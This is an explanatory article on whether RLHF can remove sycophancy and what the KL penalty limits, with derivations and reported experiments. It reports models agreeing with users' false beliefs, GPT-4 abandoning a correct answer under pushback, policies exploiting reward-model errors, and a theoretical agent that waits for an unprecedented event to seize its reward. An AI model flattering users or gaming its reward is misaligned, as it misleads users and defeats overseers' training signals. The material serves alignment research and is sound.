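# Can RLHF remove sycophancy, and what does the KL penalty actually limit?

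## Sycophancy, training from human feedback, and the KL penalty

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view when the evidence or sound judgement calls for correction. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their brother never came home last night, and that the police won't take a report until he has been missing for 24 hours. This is a common misconception, one of 266 that Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected for experiments on whether people prefer agreement or correction (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). The chatbot could reply that there is no need to wait and that the user should call now. If it instead accepts the rule and offers advice on getting through the day, the reply is sycophantic, even if the advice is kind and well written.

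Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to like agreement, the assistant can learn to agree. RLHF typically also includes a KL penalty, which lowers the assistant's reward as it moves away from the model as it stood before the reinforcement learning. This section covers whether a finite amount of this training can ever remove sycophancy, and how far the penalty limits what the model ends up saying. Both questions have an exact mathematical part and a messier empirical part.

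### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" loosely, and Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, call it a "fragmented construct". Sharma and colleagues use it for any unwanted way of seeking human approval. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as telling users what they want to hear, and gives an extreme case from April 2025. A user told GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful".

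Flattery of that sort can't be checked against a correct answer, which is one reason most experiments use factual claims instead. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that adding a vector to a model's internal activations could raise its rate of false agreement while hardly changing its rate of excessive praise. A result about agreement with mistaken users therefore may not carry over to flattery. The formulas below describe agreement with mistaken users.

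A model that repeats a user's mistake because it doesn't know better is not sycophantic. If it would tell anyone who asked that the police require a 24-hour wait, telling this user the same thing is an error, not deference. Asking the same question with no opinion attached shows whether the model knows the right answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions on which the right answer, under a neutral prompt, was at least 2.7 times as probable as its nearest rival and appeared in at least 80% of 50 samples. A model that passes this filter for 18 − 12 but answers 5 because the user believes it is 5 is deferring. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar check with poems. The assistants could name John Donne as the author of "Song", but when a user credited it to Sylvia Plath, an assistant would analyse it as Plath's.

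Warranted agreement is harder to distinguish from sycophancy, because users are often right, and even a user who is wrong may have offered a good reason. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting an answer as sycophantic only when three conditions all hold: the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image; the answer shifts toward it; and the shift degrades what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a needed correction or leaving a premise unexamined. Warmth alone does not meet the last condition, so a gentle correction to the worried sibling is not sycophantic. A reply that never mentions the 24-hour rule but helps the user plan to call tomorrow would count, because it proceeds as if the premise were true.

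In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge a model's change of answer by the support the user's claim had when the user made it, rather than by whether the new answer is correct, because credible evidence can lead to a wrong answer and a bare assertion can happen to be true. In one exchange that Sharma and colleagues print, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. The user replied only that they didn't think that was right and asked whether it was sure. GPT-4 apologised and switched to India. Reconsidering would have been reasonable if the user had pasted in a production table from a reputable agency, even if the table later proved wrong.

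Ignoring this distinction makes a stubborn model look honest. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers to match a suggestion, on questions where half the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so Opus 5 seems less sycophantic. But when the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still changed its answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

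### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The model then gives a probability distribution over possible continuations of a text. It is called a policy when the continuations are treated as answers to a prompt, and is written π(y|x), the probability of answer y given prompt x. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example answers, so that it responds to a request instead of just continuing the text.

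The next step is to collect human comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four candidate texts, because people had struggled to give consistent absolute scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked raters to pick the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post. They trained and monitored their raters closely, and the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy even when everyone judges carefully.

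A reward model turns these choices into scores. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs by taking the SFT model and adding an output that gives a single number, r(x, y), for each prompt and answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores predict an even split. A one-point lead predicts that people will choose the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the data. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

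The formula can also be used to calculate the difference in reward from the raters' preferences. If 60% of raters prefer the answer that goes along with the 24-hour rule, the best-fitting reward for that answer is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher than for the correction. The formula doesn't account for why the raters preferred that answer or which answer is true.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. These early papers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the algorithm. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the same sequence of SFT, reward model and PPO to general instructions, producing InstructGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter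 GPT-3.

A model trained this way learns raters' shortcuts as well as their judgement. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that became what the researchers called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from news articles 98% of the time. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and raters can check it quickly. They preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. The researchers concluded that the raters had evaluated a different quality from the one the model was meant to learn.

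### The KL penalty

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a fixed reference policy π_ref, often the SFT model, it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, agree and correct, and let the reference policy agree 20% of the time. If training raises that to 50%, the divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.223 nats. If training instead eliminates agreement, so that the policy always corrects, the divergence is ln(1/0.8), which is also 0.223 nats. Always agreeing costs more, ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 nats. The measure registers how far the policy has gone and takes no account of whether it went toward the truth.

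RLHF subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the reward. The full objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the answers the policy gives. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, implementations often estimate the penalty token by token, from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, and add the reward model's score once at the end of the answer.

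The number β sets how heavily distance from the reference policy counts against reward. Suppose the reward model scores agreement 0.41 points above correction, as in the example of the 60% majority. Moving from 20% to 50% agreement then adds about 0.12 points to the average reward. With β = 0.1 the penalty for this move is only 0.022 points, but with β = 1 it is 0.22 points, which outweighs the gain. A smaller increase in agreement would still be worthwhile at β = 1. Eliminating agreement would incur the same penalty as moving to 50% and would also reduce the average reward. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty is exactly the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward divided by β.

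β weighs reward against KL divergence, measured in nats, so its size means little without the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1, and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

Papers also define β differently. Here β multiplies the KL term, as in Ziegler, Stiennon and the 2026 textbook, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies the KL term by β⁻¹ instead, so a larger β means stronger optimization for the reward. A β of 0.1 in one convention is a β of 10 in the other, and "sycophancy rises with β" has opposite meanings in the two.

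Ziegler and colleagues took the idea of a KL penalty from work by Natasha Jaques and others on generating music and dialogue. They used it to keep the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, where raters judged only how cheerful or vivid a passage was, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic. When they trained a model without the penalty, using a classifier of positive sentiment as the reward, it continued a passage of fiction with strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

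Stiennon and colleagues kept the first two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it stops the policy from producing summaries too unlike those the reward model saw in training. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the penalised objective as a form of Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the reason most people would give now, that a policy trained only to maximise the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

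None of these reasons concerns whether an answer is true. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, including any tendency the reference policy already has to agree with users. An accident at OpenAI shows that a model trained with the penalty can write fluently and still behave badly. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code reversed the sign of the reward, while the penalty still pushed the model toward natural language. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

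### What "irreducible" can mean

The claim that RLHF leaves some sycophancy irreducible can mean three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

Calling sycophancy irreducible can mean that the probability of a sycophantic answer never reaches exactly zero. A language model gives every possible string of words some probability, and the penalised objective reweights the reference policy's answers without reducing any of their probabilities to zero. In this sense, sycophancy is irreducible whether it appears in one conversation in a billion or in half of them.

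The reward used in RLHF can itself favour agreement with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues study the reward tilt, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers on prompts where the user is wrong. Where the tilt is positive, the training target is wrong, so optimising the reward better does not reduce sycophancy.

It can also mean that the labels lack the information needed to tell agreement from truth. A rater who also believes in the 24-hour rule will mark the agreeing answer as better in good faith, and a rater with no way to check may do the same if the answer is persuasive enough. Their choices are then the same as they would be if the rule were real, and a larger reward model would only reproduce them more exactly.

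## How the KL penalty limits the change in a sycophantic answer's probability

The KL-penalised objective is one of the few parts of RLHF with an exact solution. The reference policy, the reward and the penalty weight β determine the probability of every answer under the optimal policy, and therefore how often that policy agrees with mistaken users. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows which policy the training moves towards.

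### The exact solution

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The expected reward and the penalty are both averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into a single sum:

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·Σ_y π(y)·ln[π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / π(y)]

The product π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) is positive for every answer the reference policy can give, but over all answers it need not sum to 1. Call its sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution,

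π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, because a KL divergence is zero between identical distributions and positive between different ones. So π* is the only optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that take many steps.

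This reweighting is called an exponential tilt. Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z then makes the probabilities sum to 1. Z is a sum over every possible answer, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that estimating it takes a lot of computation. However, Z cancels when comparing the probabilities of two answers to the same prompt.

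### The odds rule

Divide π* for an agreeing answer by π* for a correcting one, and Z cancels:

odds of agreeing = reference odds × e^(Δ/β), where Δ = r(agree) − r(correct)

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time and corrects the user the other 70%, so the odds of agreeing are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Suppose also that the reward model scores correction one point higher than agreement, so Δ = −1. With β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the odds by e^(−2) ≈ 0.135, which lowers the probability of agreeing to about 5.5%. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and the probability falls to about 0.002%.

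If the reward favours agreement by half a point (Δ = +0.5), then at β = 0.1 the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e^5 ≈ 148, and the policy agrees 98.5% of the time. The table gives the agreement rate for three values of β, with the divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| β | Reward favours correction by 1 | Reward favours agreement by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% (0.07 nats) | 41.4% (0.03 nats) |
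| 0.5 | 5.5% (0.19 nats) | 53.8% (0.12 nats) |
| 0.1 | 0.002% (0.36 nats) | 98.5% (1.11 nats) |

So at the same β, the formula can give a sycophantic answer a probability near zero or near one, depending on the sign of Δ. That sign depends on what raters preferred and how the reward model generalised from their choices. Lowering β makes either outcome more extreme.

If Δ is zero, training doesn't change the answers' relative probabilities, whatever the value of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about correct answers that all earn the same reward. The relative probabilities of those answers stay where the reference policy put them, however weak the penalty. By the same reasoning, a 30% agreement rate stays at 30% if the reward doesn't depend on sycophancy.

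A small majority of raters can greatly increase the probability of a sycophantic answer. A Bradley-Terry reward difference is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so if the developer uses the scores without rescaling them, the tilt multiplies the reference odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. When 60% of raters prefer agreement, their odds are 1.5. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is 1.5^10, or about 58, which raises the probability of agreement from 30% to 96%.

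The change in agreement also depends on the reference policy's agreement rate, p. Shapira and colleagues observe that the change scales with p(1 − p), and conclude that there is almost nothing to amplify when the reference policy is confident in its own knowledge. This is right when optimisation is weak, but at β = 0.1 and Δ = +0.5, a policy that starts out agreeing 0.1% of the time ends up agreeing 13% of the time.

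Dymetman shows the same dependence by fixing the target share of acceptable answers and solving for β, with a reward of 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for the rest. To make 90% of answers acceptable, β has to be 0.23 if the base model's share is 10% and 0.45 if it is 50%. If the base model's share is already 90%, no tilt is needed. A published value of β therefore gives little idea of how sycophantic the resulting model is.

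"Agree" and "correct" are each large sets of differently worded answers with different rewards. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact version of the rule for such sets, in which e^(Δ/β) is replaced by the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers divided by the same average over correcting answers, both taken under the reference policy. These exponential averages give most weight to the highest-reward answers in each set, so the difference in plain average reward can wrongly predict whether agreement becomes more or less likely relative to correction.

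Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1%, perhaps unusually warm ones, score 1.5. Corrections then score almost a full point higher on average. At β = 0.5, agreement falls from 30% to 6.5%. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 raises agreement to 39%, and at β = 0.05 it reaches 99%, because the few warm answers now make up almost all of the model's output. The extreme case is heavy-tailed reward errors, where ever rarer answers score ever higher.

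### The tilt as Bayesian inference

The odds rule has the form of Bayes's theorem, in which posterior odds equal prior odds times a likelihood ratio. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) proves that the match is exact. The paper assumes a reward r that is always negative, so that e^r lies between 0 and 1, and treats e^r as the probability that an answer counts as "optimal". For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then e^r is the probability that it is inoffensive. With β = 1, the best penalised policy is the reference policy conditioned on the answer being optimal.

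On this reading, the reward is evidence, and β sets its strength. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing only a modest update, and a very weak one as amounting to treating the observation as close to absolute truth. In the 30% example with Δ = −1, a β of 0.5 is equivalent to evidence of about 7 to 1 against agreeing, and a β of 0.1 to about 22,000 to 1.

The evidence in this Bayesian update is about what the reward favours, and only indirectly about what is true. If raters liked the answer that repeats a false belief, a flawless update moves the policy toward repeating it.

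Korbak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can go wrong either because the target distribution fails to capture the task or because training approximates that distribution badly. Sycophancy that comes from a positive Δ is a fault in the target distribution.

### The non-zero remainder

For any finite reward and any β above zero, e^(r/β) is positive, so every answer that the reference policy could give keeps some probability under π*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) infers from this that a KL penalty prevents collapse onto a single answer. GX-Chen and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that with the low β in common use, the objective itself specifies a collapsed distribution. Both statements are correct, because a probability can be positive and still negligible. At 0.002%, the policy in the example agrees with about one mistaken user in 51,000. Few people would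 call an assistant with that rate sycophantic, although if it met ten million such users a day, it would still endorse about 195 false beliefs.

The formula also limits how small the remainder can get. If all rewards for a prompt lie within a range R, then ln Z lies between the lowest and the highest value of r/β, and it follows that for every answer

|ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y))| ≤ R/β

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no answer's probability can change by more than a factor of e^10, about 22,000. The same limit applies to the total probability of any set of answers, so if the probability of agreeing starts at 30%, it cannot drop below about 0.0014%.

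The KL penalty's limit on the change in probability holds only if the reward is bounded. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider two answers, one of which raters always prefer. The Bradley-Terry model can fit a 100% preference only with an infinite reward difference, and the other answer then gets probability zero, however large the KL coefficient β is.

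A small sample can easily produce a unanimous record by chance. If 80% of people prefer an answer and only three of them compare the pair, all three will choose it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues find the problem most acute in Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Reward models in ordinary RLHF tend to underfit such data, which keeps their scores finite. The answer that loses every comparison, and so gets a probability of exactly zero, may be the correction rather than the sycophantic answer.

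### What it costs to remove agreement

A policy that never agrees with the mistaken user, and otherwise keeps the reference policy's correcting answers in their original proportions, gives each of those answers 1/(1 − p) times its old probability. Its divergence from the reference policy is therefore

−ln(1 − p)

If the reference policy agrees with the user with probability p = 0.3, removing agreement altogether requires a KL divergence of 0.36 nats from that policy. Dymetman proves that no policy free of unacceptable answers can be closer. At β = 0.1, if correcting the user earns one point more reward than agreeing, full removal gains 0.3 points of reward and incurs a penalty of less than 0.04. Full removal requires only 0.05 nats if the reference policy agrees 5% of the time, and 2.3 nats even if it agrees 90% of the time.

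A model that always gives the sycophantic answer has a KL divergence of at least −ln p from the reference model, where p is the reference model's probability of giving that answer. This is 1.2 nats in the 30% example. If the reference model already corrects users more often than not, the penalty is smaller for never agreeing than for always agreeing. The KL penalty toward a partly sycophantic reference is a weak obstacle to honesty, provided the reward for correction exceeds the reward for agreement by much more than β.

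Why, then, does the best policy not go all the way to zero? Write q for the new agreement rate. As q changes, the divergence changes at the rate

ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))

and this falls without limit as q approaches zero. Starting from a policy that never agrees, a tiny amount of agreement loses reward at a fixed rate of one point per unit of probability, while the saving in penalty per unit is unboundedly large. Some agreement always pays. The gain and the loss balance where the log-odds have moved by exactly Δ/β, which is the odds rule again. Without any penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the optimum would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Agreement would then be exactly 0% or exactly 100%, and if one answer scored highest the policy would repeat it word for word every time.

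Removing the last small probability of agreement barely changes the objective. In the derivation above, any policy π scores β·KL(π‖π*) below the best policy, π*. With β = 0.1 and Δ = −1, a policy that never agrees scores about two millionths of a reward point below π*.

The same identity limits how far a policy can be from the exact solution, π*, when training stops early. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version that covers sequences of decisions, in which a policy whose objective is within ε of the maximum is within ε/β nats of π*. If a run ends 0.01 points short of the maximum at β = 0.1, the policy is 0.1 nats from π* and may still give the sycophantic answer 1.7% of the time, nearly 900 times the exact figure of 0.002%. In practice, imprecise optimisation is likely to leave far more sycophancy than the theorem about non-zero probabilities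 requires.

Neural networks also cannot represent every distribution. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model of three-token sequences, which are valid if their first and last tokens match. The trained model chose each token by looking only at the one before it, so it could not reproduce the exact tilt. At β = 0.1 it almost always produced valid sequences, as the formula predicts, but it put 97% of its probability on one of the nine valid sequences. The exact tilt would have kept all nine in their original proportions. A trained model may thus correct people as often as the odds rule implies, but with much less variety in how it does so.

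### Why a filter can reach zero

Filtering can reduce the probability of an unwanted reply to zero, which the tilt cannot do. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. A filter discards any reply that contains a curse and draws another, so the other replies keep their relative probabilities. In the 30% example, a filter that discarded agreement would need 1.4 draws per answer on average.

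Training cannot use the filtered distribution as its target in the same objective, because a standard language model gives some probability even to the strings the filter forbids, which makes the KL divergence from the model to the filtered distribution infinite. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks, the exponential tilt approaches the filtered distribution and its agreement rate tends to zero, but the KL divergence from the tilt to the filtered distribution remains infinite at every positive β.

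The filter removes every sycophantic answer only if it recognises them all, which is much harder than spotting a swear word. If it misses 2% of agreeing answers and never discards a correction, 0.85% of the answers that get through still agree with the user. That is over 400 times the share that the tilt leaves at β = 0.1 when the reward is correct. A reward built on the same faulty detector would miss the same answers, and lowering β would not fix that.

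### KL divergence as a budget

So far the reward has been known. Often it isn't, or nobody trusts it, and the only available figure is how far the policy has moved from its reference. Pinsker's inequality turns that distance into a limit on behaviour:

|π(agree) − π_ref(agree)| ≤ √(KL/2)

A KL divergence of one nat allows the probability of a sycophantic answer to change by up to 71 percentage points. This is a weak limit, since a policy that started at 5% agreement could be as high as 76%.

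A sharper limit follows from sorting all answers into two groups, agreeing and correcting. Merging answers into groups can only lower a KL divergence, so

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

where p is the old agreement rate and q the new one. Dymetman shows that an exponential tilt with a yes/no reward meets this limit exactly, so no better one exists that depends only on p and the divergence. From a start of 5%, one nat allows a rise to about 56%. Certainty costs ln 20, or about 3 nats. In the 30% example, a divergence of 0.1 nats is compatible with any agreement rate from 11% to 51%.

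Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that KL divergence is the safest of the usual distance measures because very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference policy remain very unlikely. How far this holds depends on the KL budget. By the two-group formula, a budget of one nat allows an answer's probability to rise from one in a million to 9.5%.

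Best-of-N sampling offers a firmer guarantee for roughly the same divergence. It draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Many papers give its divergence from the reference as exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound:

KL(best-of-N‖π_ref) ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

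In the counterexample, two answers are equally likely. As N increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that N draws almost never repeat one, which is roughly true of long free-form replies if N is modest.

Beirami and colleagues also derive the probability that best-of-N returns a given answer y, which is F^N − G^N. F is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than y, and G is the share that score strictly lower. F and G differ by y's reference probability, and neither exceeds 1, so best-of-N returns y with at most N times its reference probability. Intuitively, the reward model can select an answer only if it appears among the N draws. The same limit applies to the total probability of agreeing answers.

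If a model starts out agreeing 5% of the time, best-of-4 can raise that to at most 18.5%, just under the cap of 20%. Its divergence is at most 0.64 nats, but another policy with that much divergence could agree 43% of the time. The difference is greater for rare answers. Best-of-6 has a divergence of at most 0.96 nats and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to at most six in a million. Policies with the same bound on divergence can therefore have very different worst cases.

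A weakness of best-of-N is that it uses only the ranking of answers, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of ten. In the 30% example, if every correction outranks every agreeing answer by any margin, best-of-4 agrees only when all four draws agree, which happens 0.8% of the time. If every agreeing answer ranks higher instead, best-of-4 agrees 76% of the time and best-of-16 agrees 99.7% of the time. The exponential tilt responds far less to a trivial reward difference unless β is also tiny.

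### How a small average hides a large change

The limits above apply to a single prompt. Developers usually average the divergence over many prompts, and most prompts contain no mistaken belief. Suppose one prompt in twenty contains one, and the reference policy agrees with the mistake 30% of the time. If the trained policy always agrees on those prompts and is unchanged on the others, the average divergence can be as low as 0.06 nats. If only one prompt in a hundred contains a mistaken belief, the average can be as low as 0.012 nats.

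The exact solution to the penalised objective treats each prompt separately and changes the policy most where rewards differ most between answers. A reward that is neutral on nearly all prompts but strongly favours agreement with mistaken users will therefore concentrate the change on prompts where the user is mistaken. If a later run uses the finished policy as its new reference, the divergence also starts again from zero.

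A large average KL divergence, however, does not necessarily mean that the model's opinions have shifted. The divergence is measured over whole answers, so a policy that has learned to write in bullet points or to apologise less may be several nats from its reference while agreeing with users exactly as often as before.

For a model that writes one token at a time, the divergence of a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. In the 30% example, a policy that always agrees can diverge from the reference policy by as little as 1.2 nats, which averages 0.004 nats per token over a 300-token reply. Almost all of this divergence can come from the first few words. Once a reply has opened with "You're right", the reference policy would also go on to agree, so the remaining tokens add little or nothing to the total.

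Cohen and colleagues develop this into a theorem about entire episodes of behaviour. Their reference policy is an idealised Bayesian predictor of trusted humans. In a new kind of situation, this predictor assigns some probability to the humans switching to another way of acting, and more if a short program can describe it. An agent penalised for diverging from the predictor can therefore wait for an unprecedented event and then adopt a simple strategy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The total divergence depends on how long a program must be to specify the goal, the event and one further number, and it stays small even if the trusted humans would never act that way.

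The paper addresses the risk of agents seizing control of their own reward, and its proof covers idealised predictors rather than trained networks. It also reports an experiment that fine-tuned a language model, with the openly available Mixtral-8x7B as the reference, and describes the resulting behaviour as bad but not catastrophic.

Agreeing with whatever the user believes is a simple strategy, and a trained policy can adopt it with a small KL divergence if the reference policy already follows it in some conversations. Suppose a user makes ten separate mistakes in a conversation. If the reference policy had an independent 30% chance of agreeing with each one, a trained policy that agreed with all ten would have a KL divergence of at least 12 nats from it. But if the reference policy agrees with the user throughout 10% of conversations, a trained policy that always behaves as it does in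 those conversations can agree with all ten mistakes with a divergence of at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for the whole conversation.

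## Whether the KL penalty protects against a flawed reward

The KL penalty is meant partly to keep the policy in the range where a higher learned reward still means a better answer. Testing whether it does requires a measure of true quality separate from the learned reward. Human ratings could provide one, but paying people to judge every stage of many training runs is expensive.

### Experiments with a simulated ground truth

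Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human raters by using a model instead. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" reward, as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

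The proxy score kept rising. The gold reward rose, flattened and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-N: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to best-of-1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested its predictions up to best-of-60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimisation could go further before quality fell. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same change in gold reward, so no fixed number of nats marks the point where a policy becomes unsafe.

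Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in a separate set of runs. At a given KL divergence, a heavier penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, an effect they called "akin to early stopping". They warned that the result might depend heavily on training settings.

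Stopping early can still prevent a lot of damage. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ran an RLHF experiment of the same design, in which the reference policy had a true reward of 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.2, and training with the KL penalty weight that gave the best true reward raised it to 16.8. The penalty therefore mainly prevented a loss of about seven points, and it improved on the reference by less than half a point. A developer who can see only the proxy reward has no direct way to find the best penalty weight.

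The final distance doesn't always determine the outcome either. Suppose a developer trains in k rounds and makes each round's result the reference for the next. The exact solution after k rounds is the same as for a single round with β divided by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirmed that the two procedures reach similar learned rewards, but found a significantly higher true reward with the repeated resets. Because the exact solutions are the same, this difference must come from the path that training takes.

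### Direct methods and larger datasets

Direct methods such as DPO also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisers of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well. Runs with a lower β, which constrains the model less tightly to the reference model, often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO, an alternative to DPO proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, was less prone to overoptimisation, and the largest IPO model showed almost no decline.

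Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem partly to answers that nobody compared. For example, one rater might prefer the first of three equally likely answers to the second, while another rater prefers the second to the first. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives those two answers equal probability, even if it moves nearly all its probability to the third answer, which does not appear in the data.

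More comparisons allow more optimisation, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-reward design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Their theory limits the gain to √min(K, ln M), ignoring constants, where K is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow with ln M, which means only about 4.6 more nats for a hundred times as many comparisons. The pattern held for both best-of-N and the exponential tilt, which they computed by reweighting sampled answers instead of training a policy.

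### When rare errors are enormous

A small KL budget offers no protection if the reward contains sufficiently large errors. Suppose the reference policy gives a badly overrated kind of answer with probability p, and training raises this to q without changing the proportions of the other answers. When q is small but much larger than p, the divergence is about

q·ln(q/p)

Suppose the trained model gives, with probability q, answers that the reward overrates by t points. This raises its average reward by about q·t. If q = 1/t, the gain is about one point however large t is, and the KL penalty depends on how quickly such answers become rarer in the original model as t grows.

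If the probability of an error larger than t falls as 1/t³, an error larger than 1,000 points has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least a point to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. With errors larger than a million points, the same gain requires less than 0.00003 nats. If the probability instead falls as e^(−t), the gain requires close to one nat in both cases.

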